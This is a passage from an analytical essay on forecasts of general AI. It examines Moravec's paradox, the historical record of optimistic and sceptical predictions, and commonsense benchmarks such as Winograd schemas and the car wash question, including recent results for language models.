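A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four boxes. Half of the tasks are then hard for machines, whether they are easy or hard for people, so the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. Now suppose we keep only 5 tasks in each of the two dull boxes, where people and machines agree, and all 25 in each of the others. Of the 30 remaining tasks that are easy for people, 25 are hard for machines. Of the 30 that are hard for people, only 5 are hard for machines. The correlation becomes (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30), or about −0.67, on a scale where −1 means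 perfect opposites.

The table repeats the calculation for two other sets of 100 tasks, again keeping one in five of the dull ones.

| Tasks in each dull box | Tasks in each interesting box | Correlation across all 100 | Correlation in the selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 15 | 35 | −0.40 | −0.84 |

In the top row, tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too, yet the selected tasks suggest the opposite. In the bottom row, the easy–hard argument is correct. Someone who sees only the selected tasks can't tell which row they came from without knowing how many dull tasks are missing. So Narayanan has a good case that the familiar examples don't support the argument, but this doesn't show that the argument is false.

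An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the paradox to memory rather than research interests. It argues that people remember the cases that surprise them and forget the ones that don't, such as single-digit arithmetic, which is easy for both people and computers. The post concludes that there is probably little or no correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines, so we can't infer from a task being easy for people that it is either easy or hard for machines.

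A commenter on the post doubted that a single scale of difficulty makes sense. On a scale where each step means a tenfold increase in what a task demands, people might find level 8 easy and level 9 difficult when recognising objects. When manipulating symbols, they might find level 0.5 easy (about 3 items) and level 1.5 very difficult (about 30 items). A machine that reaches level 5 at both can then do all of these symbol tasks and none of the object tasks, which is the pattern Moravec saw. Yet within each kind of task, whatever is harder for people is also harder for the machine. The numbers are invented, but because the human range in this example covers only about one step, a machine could go from hopeless to better than people quite quickly.

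### Open-ended reasoning and computer vision

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well only in closed settings like chess, where somebody can write down all the rules. Reasoning in open settings such as law or science needs common sense, which people who use the easy–hard argument count as hard, so by their own account this reasoning is hard too. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, rather than being a separate skill.

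Narayanan's objection counts more against the popular slogan than against Moravec, who put common sense on the hard side. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He thought AI's success with rational thought covered only about a millionth of the problem. But anyone who uses the paradox to predict that machines will soon do science has to answer the objection, because success at chess doesn't show that the abstract part of science is easy if that part also requires common sense.

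Narayanan suggests that how hard a task is for a machine depends on whether the machine can check its work. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments can't get quick, accurate feedback on which are good. Medical reasoning is also limited by how much anyone knows about medicine. On this account, mathematics that people find hard could be easy for machines wherever a computer can check the proofs. In January 2026, Narayanan judged that machines still could not replace human experts in law or research, though that judgment may become outdated.

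Computer vision, once a standard case of something easy for people and hard for machines, is his example of a supposed barrier that fell. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning sharply improved performance at tasks such as recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before *Mind Children* appeared, but they needed graphics chips to run it at scale, and hardly anyone had thought of using those for AI. Moravec had listed neural networks and massive parallelism among the fads of the 1980s, but both contributed to the breakthrough.

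The breakthrough fits what Moravec said in another way. In 1998 he tied progress in vision to computing power, from tracking a white line at one million instructions a second to following roads at a hundred million, and he expected vision to improve as computers did. The breakthrough is more of a problem for people who take the paradox as reassurance. Someone who in 2011 pointed to forty years of slow progress would have had no warning of what came next, and Narayanan thinks robotics could surprise people in the same way.

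Some readers of AI as Normal Technology thought he had missed the point of the paradox. One wrote that it contrasts messy physical reality with neat abstractions. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, at four bits for each of the 64 squares, while exabytes would not fully describe a flower. This reason to expect robotics to be hard doesn't depend on evolution, and the reader expected no sudden breakthrough. But a robot doesn't need a full description of a flower to pick it. Programs that recognise objects also succeed by ignoring most of the detail in an image, so the amount of detail in the world does not by itself show how hard a task is.

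### The argument cuts both ways

The commenter who thought Mitchell was wrong to dismiss GPT-3 also replied to her that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy too. Another commenter answered that chess and Go are finite games with fixed pieces and rules, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. That difference is a fair reason not to infer that mathematics and physics are easy, but they still might be. A sceptic who says that chess only looked hard needs a further reason to think that research really is hard.

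Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, used the paradox to work out a speculative order in which tasks might be automated. He started with the human genome, which holds less than one gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which could hold 100 terabytes at one byte each. Evolution therefore can't have encoded people's detailed skills in their genes. It could shape the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but each brain has to learn the rest.

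Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. Leading AI systems already use more computation than that, and far more data, but they are not better than people at everything. He infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks. He expects to find them in skills that are old and that natural selection strongly favoured, such as seeing and moving. Basic communication is also old, but it was not strongly favoured, because being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

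Erdil argues that strong natural selection for a skill leaves nearly everyone about equally good at it, which people mistake for the task being easy. He therefore proposes looking at the gap between the median person and the best after equal training. The wider the gap, the earlier he expects machines to do the task, especially if there is plenty of training data. He expects them to do the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research) early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of high-level management. He expects them to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late because that work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but he does not put them in the late group because their jobs need little complex perception or movement.

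In comments on a repost of Erdil's essay, one reader objected that physical skill varies enormously too, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another replied that an ordinary thirty-year-old can walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runner takes, but would not beat a top chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time. This reply compares times in the marathon but wins in chess, and the walker would have no chance of winning the marathon either. Until someone finds a common unit for these gaps, the rule can't rank very different tasks.

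Erdil's order would have different implications for general AI depending on how the term is defined. If general AI only has to match people at mental tasks, the easy–hard argument is a reason to take early dates more seriously, because it suggests that research and software are easier than they look. If general AI also has to do housework, the argument is a reason to expect a delay.

The order in which tasks will be automated also doesn't tell us when they will be, so someone can believe that machines will do research before housework and still think that both are far off. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years, although remote work doesn't require a plumber's manual skill.

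### What a fair test would need

Erdil and Narayanan disagree about a testable question. Erdil rejects the idea that how hard a task is for humans is unrelated to how hard it is for machines, and thinks evolutionary history explains why the connection is hard to see. Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. Trading examples won't settle the disagreement, because each side can find many that support its view.

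A fair test needs tasks sampled without regard to how interesting they are. It is not obvious how to do this, since arithmetic could count as one task or as a million separate sums. Testers could ask a random sample of people what they are doing at random moments of the day, so that each activity counts in proportion to the time it takes. For a forecast about economically valuable work, it would make more sense to sample only paid hours. Either sample would include the dull tasks that are easy for both people and AI, but it would miss many that are hard for both, because people spend little time on things they can't do. The testers would have to draw those from a separate list, such as open problems in many fields, and decide beforehand how much weight to give them.

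Testers would also need to define "hard" before looking at any machine's results. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that Narayanan's examples mix several meanings. Soccer is difficult to learn, while searching for information is easy for anyone who can read but takes a long time. The same task can count as easy or hard depending on whether testers measure training, time on the task or the share of people who succeed. The machine also has to do the same task as the person. If the task is to play chess at a board, a program that receives the moves by keyboard has done only part of it. Testers should compare tasks within each kind as well as across kinds, because difficulty for people and difficulty for machines could be positively correlated within object recognition and within symbol manipulation, but negatively correlated when the two are combined.

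## The record of forecasts by optimists and sceptics

Mitchell uses the three arguments to explain why forecasts of general AI fail, so the forecasts are part of the evidence. Optimists have been predicting dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. Some of the sceptics' confident claims have also turned out wrong.

### What the optimists predicted

In November 1957, Herbert Simon told operations researchers that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He also made four predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quoted in full in 1965.

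| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, but a mathematician had posed it in 1933 |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date; in 1997 a concert audience mistook a program's piece for Bach |
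| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened |

Simon's chess forecast is the easiest to score, and it was off by thirty years. His theorem forecast is harder to score because he didn't say what would count as important, or whether the machine had to come up with the question as well as the proof. Language models have produced newer candidates for such a theorem, more than half a century after the deadline.

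In 1965 some people thought computers were close to proving an important new theorem. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised it for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus looked the proof up and found that historians credit it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus counted this as the first of the field's forecasts to reach its deadline and fail.

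Forecasts of general AI soon followed, and Mitchell quotes three. In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human job by 1980. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within ten or fifteen years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which even on a generous reading means by about 2000. Dreyfus, however, also quotes Shannon, from a book published in 1962, as saying that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any then in existence.

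More recent optimists have missed dates for narrower goals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry by September 2025, though AI's share of the work has kept growing, as he expected.

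### What the sceptics predicted

In 1965 Dreyfus said which tasks digital computers could do, but he gave no dates. He thought they could manage rote association and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses or checkers. He expected little progress in chess and Go, which were also formal but, in his view, too complex to calculate out. He thought ordinary language, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns were beyond digital computers altogether. He concluded from the field's difficulties that "the boundary is near", and that only machines of an entirely different sort would get past it.

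Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and Dreyfus reported no real improvement since. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, describes arranging for Dreyfus to play a newer program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence about chess programs as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

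That is a fair defence of the sentence, but not of the claim about the boundary. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not world champion and did not think like a person, he was only denying that computers would be superhuman or humanlike, and had no reason to call his opponents deluded. If he said yes, his way of locating the boundary had failed on the example he discussed at greatest length.

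Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities, and that his theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus treated chess and checkers as different in kind because chess has too many possible continuations. Papert suggested an average of about 30 legal moves per position in chess and 7 in checkers, so looking n moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, means examining 30ⁿ or 7ⁿ sequences. A computer that can examine a billion sequences can look six moves ahead in chess (30⁶ is 729 million) and ten in checkers (7¹⁰ is 282 million). A computer a million times as powerful can look ten moves ahead in chess too, and seventeen in checkers. Chess is still harder to search, but the difference is one of degree.

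Deep Blue won thirty years later, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus had called "counting out". He believed that good players first sense which part of the board matters and only then start to calculate. He may well have been right about people, but he was wrong about the kind of computer it would take to win, because a machine didn't need to play that way. Simon had been wrong about when a computer would become champion.

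Dreyfus made another mistake that is easy to repeat. According to Papert, nearly all of Dreyfus's references were to early work collected in anthologies, so he was judging the field on results that were several years old. Papert also insisted in his memo that AI was not stagnating, but within a few years the field was in its first winter.

Forecasters have also underestimated language models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how well AI would do on several tests by 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their answers with the results. On three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, academic knowledge and questions about long texts, the superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching the scores it did at only 7% to 20%,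 and the experts at 21% to 44%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

All four forecasts underestimated AI, but the errors probably share a cause, since better training raised all the scores together. The forecasts were also about test results, and a forecaster who was wrong about an olympiad can still be right that general AI is decades away. The errors do count against the view that experts always expect too much of AI.

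### Studies of past forecasts

Embarrassing quotations are easy to find on either side, so a systematic collection of predictions is more useful. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had found the predictions by searching the literature.

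Armstrong turned each of the 95 forecasts into a single year so that he could compare them. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, reasoning that the list held about as many of each. He also labelled 62 forecasts expert and 33 non-expert.

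The expert forecasts varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after their forecast, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the theory that people tend to predict AI just in time to save them from dying.

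Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest, and the researchers suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. But the sample is small, and a forecast's date partly determines whether it is included. A forecast made in 2000 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, however bad it was. The resemblance between experts and non-experts shows that being an expert made little visible difference to the dates people chose, but it does not show that the two groups are equally accurate, as the researchers acknowledge.

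Psychologists who study expert judgment find that it is best on repetitive tasks where people quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts general AI may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish hard work, which managers can schedule fairly well, from new insight. Nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture open since the nineteenth century. If general AI needs ideas of that kind, we can't use a steady trend in computing power to predict when they will come.

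The best-known failed forecasts may be unusual. In its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, AI Impacts, a group that studies expectations about AI, disputes the common view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. It finds that forecasts look fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early optimistic ones. The most widely quoted forecasts, Simon's and Shannon's, are among the earliest.

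In a second study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) closely examined a few forecasts, trying to judge each using only what people could have known at the time. They began with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on one or more problems such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. Armstrong and his colleagues found the plan careful and the organisers as well qualified as anyone alive. A sensible reader in 1955 would therefore have trusted the forecast, which turned out to be badly wrong.

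Dreyfus did much better. He was an outsider with no background in computing, and his paper was full of insults, but the graders called his criticisms "astoundingly prescient". He had seen that optimism would fade again and that the programs of the day would be unable to handle ambiguity. The graders marked him down for taking his claims to extremes and for failing to foresee that researchers would find new methods. Their grade for his chess prediction looks generous. They credit him with predicting that decent chess computers were still a long way off, but by Papert's account MIT had one within about two years that played "creditably good tournament chess".

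Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers score the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in a 1999 book. They split the predictions into 172 statements, allowed until 2011 for them to come true, and collected 531 verdicts. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. The researchers thought 42% was impressive for such specific claims. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%). This gap is a reason to be wary of any forecaster's account of their own record. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his own judgment.

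### Recent forecasts and what they forecast

Recent forecasts range from the present to the next century, but they are not all about the same thing. Jensen Huang has claimed that AGI has already arrived. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates.

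*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

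| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI codes as well as the best people in AI research, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
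| Same survey | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Some of this spread arises because the forecasts define their targets differently. An AI that writes excellent research code might be very bad at running a meeting, and coding skill alone would not enable it to do physical tasks such as changing a nappy. It could meet the *AI 2027* standard for coding on time without matching people across most cognitive tasks. Someone could therefore consistently accept both March 2027 for coding and 2047 for every task.

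Forecasts on the site Metaculus show the same effect. One question is about a "weakly general" system that can pass a conversation test, answer common-sense and school mathematics questions, and play an old video game. Another is about a system that can also pass a long, adversarial conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions. For years, forecasters have expected the second system to arrive several years after the first. Assembling the car requires handling objects, which should be difficult if the easy–hard argument is right.

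However, definitions can't explain the last two rows of the table. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it is 69 years later. The survey asked different researchers the two questions, and people seem to think of different obstacles when they hear "occupation" than when they hear "task". If a change of wording can move the answer that much, neither date deserves much weight, although it is still informative that many researchers think general AI could come within a few decades.

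Some forecasts also differ in substance. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coding leads to much faster AI research, which leads to superhuman ability at nearly everything within the year. Erdil expected automating remote work to take about two decades. Remote work includes coding and research, so the two forecasts would differ even if they used the same definition. They differ on how much one capability speeds up the rest, which is close to the subject of the first-step argument.

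### What the failures can tell us

Forecasts of general AI are hard to score because, until it arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed counts as a failure, whether general AI is one year away or a hundred. Suppose it arrives in the middle of 2035. Someone who predicted 2034 would be wrong, even if their reasoning was nearly perfect. A sceptic who has said every January since 1957 that general AI would not arrive in the next ten years would have been right 69 times, through 2025. The sceptic would first be wrong in January 2026, when general AI was less than ten years away and an accurate forecast mattered.

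So the string of failed forecasts is poor evidence that general AI is still far off, but better evidence that the forecasters were overconfident. Simon and Shannon gave short deadlines with little sign of doubt, and people with similar credentials who do the same today deserve less trust. But the sample is small, and people remember the most quotable cases. The early failures also concerned programs that people wrote by hand, on machines such as the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory. The time needed to get from those programs to general AI is a poor guide to the time needed from language models. Forecasts of chess, olympiads and other intermediate goals are more useful, because either side can turn out to be wrong.

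Whether the three fallacies caused the errors is a separate question. Newell, Shaw and Simon came close to admitting the first-step fallacy in 1958, when they repeated the predictions about mathematics and music and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Their chess program was not yet fully debugged. They were reasoning in the way Dreyfus objected to, but this doesn't show that the reasoning produced the error. They may already have been confident and looked for support afterwards. They could also have been right about the methods and wrong about how much computing power they would need.

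The evidence for the easy–hard fallacy is weaker. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth group went wrong partly because they trusted human intuition about which tasks are difficult, but admit that their reading of the group's unstated reasons is somewhat subjective. Simon's 1957 list fits this explanation badly. Chess, theorems, composing and psychological theory are all hard for people, so if his only mistake had been to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, he would have predicted these achievements too late rather than too early.

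Reading print is a better example of a task that literate people find easy. Dreyfus reports a claim from August 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, by then a leading sceptic, passed on a best estimate of five years for a reliable print reader. A machine that could read ordinary books in many typefaces went on show in 1976, 17 years after the first of these deadlines. The computer chess champion came 30 years after Simon's deadline, so the reading forecast was less mistaken if we count the years of delay. It was more mistaken relative to the time predicted, because reading took more than nine times as long as forecast and chess took only four times as long. We could therefore judge either forecast the more mistaken, since we have only two cases and no agreed measure of error.

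The common-sense argument fits the failure of early machine translation, which went wrong in the way Bar-Hillel had predicted. It has little to do with chess, which doesn't require everyday knowledge such as the fact that plastic plants don't need water.

A proper test would start with a large set of forecasts that include reasons, among them sceptical forecasts and ones that came true. People who don't know the outcomes would separate the forecasts that rely on one impressive success from those that rely on something else, such as a long trend. If the first-step fallacy is a cause of overoptimism, the first group should be more overoptimistic than the second about the same goals over similar periods. If the easy–hard fallacy is a cause, forecasters should be too optimistic about seeing and handling things, and less so, or even too pessimistic, about tasks such as mathematics. The 2022 olympiad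 forecasts fit the prediction about mathematics, but nobody has compared them with the same people's forecasts about household chores. Testing the common-sense argument would mean checking whether the systems that fell short failed mostly on cases that need everyday knowledge.

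## Tests written to expose a lack of common sense

A machine that answers every question correctly on a quiz about everyday facts may still fail to use those facts when it needs them. Researchers have therefore written short questions that people answer by using such facts without noticing. The best-known kind is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. In it, a city council refuses some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and readers take "they" to mean the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators.

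### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines with pairs of this kind, which he called Winograd schemas. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the rules in a 2012 paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A question with only two possible answers prevents a program from dodging it with a joke, as it can in conversation.

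The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Testers ask which object "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The reader has to work out which object is supposed to go inside the other, and know that it won't fit if it is too big or the container is too small.

The pairing protects the test against many tricks. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for both sentences, so it gets one right and one wrong. The same is true of any method that ignores the swapped word. Testers choose one sentence from each pair at random, so such a program should score about 50%.

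A program could still get the answer from the swapped word alone, so Levesque and colleagues ruled out pairs that allow this. In one such pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. A program can tell what "they" refers to without understanding the sentence, since only the women could be pregnant and only the pills carcinogenic. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus, the researchers also changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" appear together too often.

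With these rules, they thought the test was "Google-proof": access to a huge body of text would not help much unless someone had already posted the answers on the web. The words "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, yet swapping one for the other reverses the answer. They claimed that a program would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing.

They used "text statistics" to mean counts of how often words or phrases occur together. A language model can do more than that. To answer the trophy question, one can replace "it" with "the trophy" in one copy of the sentence and with "the suitcase" in another, then see which version the model gives the higher probability. That probability depends on how all the words combine, including which object is supposed to go inside the other. So a method trained only on text could answer questions that word counts would not.

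### How machines passed the test

Machines did badly at first. In the only contest, held in 2016, six systems tried a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions taken from ordinary writing. The best scored 58%. According to the official web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize or reached the round with real Winograd schemas. On the published schemas, the first better-than-chance score was 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

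Scores then rose very quickly. In May 2019, a system by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, got 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In November, another team reached 90.1%, against about 95% for people (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). Both teams took a language model that had already learned from large amounts of text and fine-tuned it, training it further on similar questions.

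The second team also built a larger and harder set, WinoGrande, because they doubted that machines had acquired common sense. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 questions and had other workers check that people would find them unambiguous. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the team then removed shortcuts. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers, and many simple programs, each trained on a random part of the set, predicted the answers from those numbers alone. The team discarded questions that more than 75% of these programs got right, because they probably contained statistical giveaways. After many rounds, 12,282 questions were left.

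*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people got 94% on WinoGrande and the best model of 2019 got 79.1%. The model had scored 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas, 11 points higher, which suggests that shortcuts had helped it there. But WinoGrande's filter removes questions that simple programs can easily answer, and a question can be easy without containing a shortcut, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the 90.1% came from shortcuts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt, though it was still wrong about twice as often as people.

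### What the passing scores show

Kocijan and colleagues include two of the challenge's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, as well as the critic Gary Marcus. They accept that machines have beaten the test but deny that this shows common sense. They think the mistake was to assume that because people use everyday knowledge to interpret a pronoun, machines must too. They write that a model's success with the trophy sentence is "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reasoning reliably about containers in general.

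They also argue that the test was flawed. Other researchers found that simple word associations give away the answers to 37 of its 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people repair roofs far more often than trees. But this accounts for only a small part of the result. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57%.

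The answers may also have leaked into the training data, which would let a model repeat an answer it has seen instead of working it out. The schemas have been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles cite the trophy sentence, so the condition that Levesque and colleagues attached to their claim no longer holds. The best check is to use unpublished questions. One version of the challenge took its test questions from a previously unreleased collection, and a system scored 89.0% on it in June 2019. So leaked answers can't be the whole explanation either, although a model can still benefit from practising on the same type of question.

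Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Elazar and others corrected for lenient scoring, leftover shortcuts and leaked knowledge together, and found that the scores of models at the time fell significantly. The study tested models fine-tuned for the task, and such a model might use what it knows about big and small containers only to interpret pronouns. This objection was strong in 2019 but is weaker against current models, which answer questions about packing, write packing lists and interpret pronouns without separate training for each.

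Anyone who agreed with Levesque and colleagues in 2012 should have been surprised by the later scores and taken them as some evidence that machines were gaining common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has better grounds for discounting the scores, because in 2011 he warned Davis by email that the prize would draw engineers into finding clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. I think he was half right, because the winning method was mostly general text prediction, and only the fine-tuning was aimed at the test.

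### Small changes that should flip the answer

If a model has only memorised a familiar question, a small change to the question should make it answer wrongly. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In June 2026 the blogger 3h4x (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, gave two Anthropic models a version in which the bat costs a dollar, so the ball does cost 10 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 5 cents in all three runs, while the newer Claude Fable 5 answered 10 cents every time. This is one person's test of one question, so it only illustrates the kind of mistake.

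Another question became famous in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had asked four chat assistants and got "walk" from all of them.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5 was right seven times. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to models and tools for improving their answers, so it has an interest in showing that models are unreliable, but it published the data. Even ten correct answers don't prove that a model is reliable, because a model that fails 7% of the time has about a 48%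 chance of being right ten times in a row (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

When a polling firm asked 10,000 people the question, only 71.5% chose to drive, although Wunderlich had written that any human instinctively knows the answer. Some of the others probably clicked without much thought, but a question that more than a quarter of respondents got wrong is an imperfect example of something everyone finds easy.

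Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly recommended driving on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into an experiment. A model may answer "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or just because it tends to favor driving. To find out which, one can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. That errand doesn't require the car, so a model that answered "drive" for the right reason should now recommend walking.

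The test has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Human raters had to agree on the answers before a pair was included. Ten models answered each version seven times. The score is the percentage of cases where a model chose the more demanding option when it was necessary, minus the percentage where it chose that option when it wasn't. A model that always chooses the more demanding option therefore scores 100 − 100 = 0.

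| | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

An ordinary test would have included only the items in the first column, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first with a perfect score. On the pairs, it ranks fourth of the ten models because it often applied a requirement that wasn't there. Nine of the ten models did worse than the raters, and one did about as well. The comparison somewhat favors people, since Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which raters mostly agreed.

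Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash, which should not affect the answer. They put the question to seven models whose inner workings are open to researchers, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car at the car wash made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but did not override the effect of distance.

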